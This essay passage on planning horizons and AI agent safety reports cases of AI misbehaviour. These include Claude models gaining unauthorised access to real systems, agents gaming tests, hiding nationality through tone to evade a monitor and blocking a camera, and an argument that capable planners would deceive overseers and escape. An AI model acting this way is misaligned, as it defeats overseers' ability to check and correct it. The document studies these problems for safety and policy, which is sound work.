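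Agents have become much better at long tasks. Sinha and colleagues cite measurements by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, showing that the length of software tasks leading models complete half the time doubled about every seven months. By late 2026, the strongest agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task takes 1,000 actions, a 50% success rate would require 99.93% accuracy per action under the formula. These agents probably make mistakes more often than that and fix many of them. Chen and colleagues treat METR's trend as a measurement, not a law, partly because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. They consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

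Some false beliefs persist despite strong evidence against them. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to have mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. The later assessment found that their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, most seriously in Claude Mythos 5. When separate copies of this model saw each tool result on its own, they judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, which lasted almost 1,900 actions, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. It explained away signs of the real internet as features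 of an elaborate simulation. Stronger hints changed its statements more than its actions, although it mostly stopped when a message stated unambiguously that the system was real. Anthropic could not establish how sincere the stated belief was. More frequent observation would not have been enough to correct it, because the problem was how the model interpreted its observations.

### Which control assumptions hold

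Robust control guarantees safety when errors have a known bound and feedback keeps the real state close to the plan. Language-model agents only partly meet these conditions, and the extent depends more on the task than on the model.

No one has a bound on the error of a language model's prediction. The model may be right most of the time and disastrously wrong once. Developers can estimate how often it is wrong, but that gives at best a probabilistic guarantee. A program comes closer to having such a bound, because its error is zero wherever its rules are correct. But this helps only if someone knows the rules, and there is no general limit on the damage a missing rule can cause.

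A tube also requires a measure of distance between states, and such measures exist for particular tasks. WorldEvolver breaks observations into simple facts, such as "the apple is in the fridge", and compares them with the predicted facts. The distance in Song and Cai's *World Model Science* combines task progress, broken constraints and several other quantities. A tube also needs feedback that reliably shrinks this distance, but none of these studies shows that an agent's feedback does so. The distance must also reflect the consequences of an error, because two bank transfers whose text differs by only one digit may send money to different people.

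A safe fallback state is easier to provide in software than in a moving vehicle. An agent editing a copy of some files can stop at any time, and its developers can discard the copy. Dong and colleagues' system for Atari games saved a checkpoint after each verified subgoal and returned to it whenever the agent got stuck. The system verified subgoals in the real game rather than relying on the model's predictions. An agent has something close to recursive feasibility if every plan ends at such a checkpoint and it can always get back to one. An agent that has paid for a flight but not yet found a hotel may have no comparable state to return to.

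Whether actions are reversible largely determines how much harm a mistake can do, a quantity called u in imitation learning theory. For a database search, u is almost zero. But if an agent deletes a record that has no backup or emails the wrong person, no later correction may help, and a small error rate per step becomes a serious problem over a long task.

How far ahead an agent should plan may change within a single task. The agent can write a long plan for a series of searches and replan only when one fails, as Otani and colleagues' results suggest. Before taking an action it can't undo, it should observe the real state again and check the plan's assumptions. The check should come from outside the agent's reasoning, for example from a test, a database query or a person. A person's approval can also serve as the reward during training, so that the agent learns to take steps that an overseer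 endorses in advance.

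## Shortening the optimisation horizon as a safety measure

A more accurate model usually justifies a longer horizon. But an agent that predicts well over many steps can also find plans that earn a high reward in ways its designers did not want, and its overseers may not recognise these plans. Shortening the optimisation horizon, the span of later rewards that training counts in favour of an action, can reduce this risk even when every prediction is correct.

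Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step hacks from those that need at least two steps. Multi-step hacks can be much harder to detect, partly because an early step can undermine the checks on later ones. The paper's example of foresight that people can't follow is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which top players first took for a blunder. A baffling move that wins at Go is a good move because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward only approximates what people want, a baffling plan with a high reward may be brilliant or harmful, and overseers can't count on being able to tell which.

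Jiang and colleagues found that a short horizon also limits overfitting to scarce data. More data fixes overfitting but does not correct a badly specified reward.

### Replacing later rewards with approval

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At step t of a task that ends at step T, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises the expected value of

r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t) r_T.

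MONA keeps the first term and replaces the rest with an approval score:

r_t + A_t.

Here A_t is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects, made without observing the action's consequences. Later rewards therefore never reinforce earlier actions. Engineers can implement this by cutting each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adding A_t to each reward and running a standard learning algorithm.

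Farquhar and colleagues proved that this objective gives the agent no incentive to influence any state or reward after the current step, whereas the ordinary objective gives it an incentive to influence all of them. The agent can still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

The MONA paper illustrates the difference with an agent that learns to make money by controlling a computer and discovers phishing. Suppose training penalises the agent when a scanner detects its malicious code. An ordinary agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would have to earn approval as a useful step in its own right, even if the overseer had never thought of this trick.

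### Easy tests, hidden nationalities and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a simple programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended mainly on the share of those tests it passed. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write trivial tests. When the problem was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent scored higher in training but much worse on hidden, high-quality tests. Both agents received the same rewards and differed only in whether the code's score also reinforced the way the agent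 had written the tests.

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the training data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored roughly that, and the ordinary agent scored higher. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality but almost never found one, because the ordinary agent conveyed it through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

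The penalty probably didn't cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still avoided mentioning it and used tone instead.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, varied the horizon directly. On a four-by-four grid, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, at which point a camera sees the box and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes. It gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step, so the second box is worth dozens of extra steps. The approval score came from the value function of a policy that pushes in only one box. With accurate approval and a one-step horizon, the agent did what the researchers intended. As they lengthened the horizon, it became more likely to block the camera. The agent planned with the exact rules of the grid, so the longer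 horizon made it less safe even without model error.

With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave strong performance without hacking. The range of safe horizons grew when blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one. A developer could not use this to choose a horizon, because nobody knows how many steps an undiscovered hack will take.

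Farquhar and colleagues also tested two bidding agents that they expected to collude under ordinary reinforcement learning. The agents never settled on colluding, so the experiment could not show whether MONA would prevent it. The language-model tests worked, but each had only two steps, and the researchers had designed them to contain a hack. They are good evidence for the mechanism but much weaker evidence about how MONA would perform on a task with hundreds of steps.

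### The overseer as a terminal value

MONA's objective has the same form as the score of a one-step plan with a terminal value, and the overseer now supplies the foresight. Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval score equals the true expected value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy for the whole task. If the score instead equals the expected value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, so MONA can improve on imitation.

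However, the overseer's predictions can be wrong. If approval is off by up to g, the agent may pick an action that is 2g worse than the best one, and over T steps the loss can reach 2gT. In a 50-step task with an error of 0.01, the loss could be as much as 1, the whole reward for the intended box in Camera Dropbox. The agent will also tend to choose actions that the overseer overrates, which is model exploitation with a person's judgement in place of the world model.

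The usual remedy for bad predictions is to compare them with outcomes, and here MONA has an awkward restriction. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the agent's summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval score. Hacking returned, because the agent learned to write in a tone that swayed the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes:

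- The safest is for overseers to ask whether an action would help them if they had to finish the task themselves. This rules out any plan they couldn't carry out.
- Overseers can instead predict how useful the action will be to the agent. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
- A prediction market might forecast better, but its traders could notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and never mention that it came from a hack.
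- If overseers let the agent finish the task and then reward the result, they are back to ordinary reinforcement learning.

An overseer who forecasts badly thus can't simply learn from what the agent's actions lead to without giving up some of the protection.

Human approval is also expensive, so in practice a trained model would often have to supply it. Heath (2026) tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* with two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval score was the difference between the two probabilities. The first two rows of the table come from data released with the original study.

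| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row offers limited reassurance because that agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and apparently failed at the task most of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training could bring back either the intended behaviour or the hacking.

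### The case for banning capable long-term planners

MONA is a method that developers may choose to use. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy paper in *Science*, want the law to forbid some far-sighted agents altogether. In a 2024 interview with Cohen, the Center for AI Policy gave the paper's definition of a long-term planning agent: an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those that it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. The argument for a ban goes like this:

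1. People who give an agent the goal of maximising its reward can also withhold that reward.
2. An agent that plans far ahead much better than people do therefore has a strong incentive to deceive them or remove them from the process, if it gets the chance.
3. Safety tests are unlikely to reveal this. A test that offers a real chance to escape is dangerous, and a capable agent may recognise a fake one and behave well until deployment.
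4. Developers should therefore not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and governments should control the resources needed to build them.

Cohen's underlying argument assumes, among other things, that the agent understands the world at least as well as people do, that it doesn't rule out tampering with its own reward as a way to get more, and that some available course of action would succeed. He accepts that harmless long-term planners could exist in theory, but thinks nobody knows how to build one that is able to escape human control but would choose not to.

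The step from training to motive is the most debatable, because an agent trained on long-run reward will not necessarily pursue reward for its own sake. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that a model with a "character" of its own might pursue hacks that its training never encouraged. The third step is harder to dismiss, since it applies to any agent that can tell a test from the real world, whatever its goal.

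Both proposals would sacrifice some capability. A MONA agent would struggle to learn anything like Move 37, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and fix their hacks. Cohen acknowledges that a ban would also stop some harmless systems. He has proposed a short-sighted alternative, an agent that works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about reward received before the door opens. It might understand its effects on the outside world but would have no reason to care about them. Its commercial use would be limited because it couldn't take part in the economy quickly.

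### Measuring an agent's horizon

A law against far-sighted agents needs a way to identify them, and the optimisation horizon isn't enough. A language model trained only to predict the next word can still write coherent paragraphs, and an agent trained on one-step rewards may likewise follow a plan that spans many steps. Nor can the horizon be inferred from performance. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent with a one-step horizon scores 91 and an agent with a two-step horizon scores −91, because the path that looks better over two steps is worse later.

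Cohen suggests using training compute as a crude proxy for dangerous capability. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that much of an agent's planning ability comes from computation while it runs, such as searching through many possible plans. That computation is also hard to measure, because agents can work in parallel and reuse stored results. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, regulators would allow sequences of T actions only once they knew that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carried very low risk.

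Actions are easier to count than horizons are to measure, but the count depends on what qualifies as one action, since a single command can start a program that runs for weeks. Steps in MONA have the same problem, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making each one small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. A cap on actions limits how long an agent works alone, but the agent can still plan beyond the cap. For example, an agent that has to stop after 100 actions could use them to prepare for the next 100. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes measuring and controlling agency directly, as a property separate from intelligence.

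### Harm that arrives after the horizon

A short-sighted agent can also cause harm because it ignores consequences that come later. Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward for every metre it drives. At the top of the ramp, an agent trained on one-step rewards will speed up, because a collision at the bottom is many steps away. Under MONA, only the overseer's approval can discourage this. If the overseer forgets how heavy the load is and approves too high a speed, the agent will not learn from the crash to start more slowly, because the penalty counts only against the last action before the impact, when braking can no longer help.

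Lengthening the horizon may not solve the problem. The loaded robot needs sixteen steps to stop. If the shortest reward hack takes ten steps, a horizon long enough for the robot to foresee the crash is also long enough for it to find the hack.

Robust control handles delayed harm by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, as in the braking example. This set stands in for everything after the plan ends, much as approval does in MONA. It is a stricter safeguard because it rules out any plan that ends outside the set, whatever its reward, whereas a large enough immediate reward can outweigh an overseer's disapproval. Unlike an overseer's judgement, the terminal set also comes with a proof of safety within the assumed error bounds.

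A safe end state doesn't prevent reward hacking, though, because an agent that has blocked the camera can still stop safely. Robust control assumes that the designer has specified the right constraints, while MONA is meant for cases where the designer has specified the wrong reward. A developer could use both by training the robot with MONA and then filtering out actions that fail a check on its stopping distance. That works for a ramp because a short formula describes the danger. For an agent that runs a company's customer service, the delayed harm might be a gradual loss of trust, and nobody has a formula for the states from which a company can regain it.
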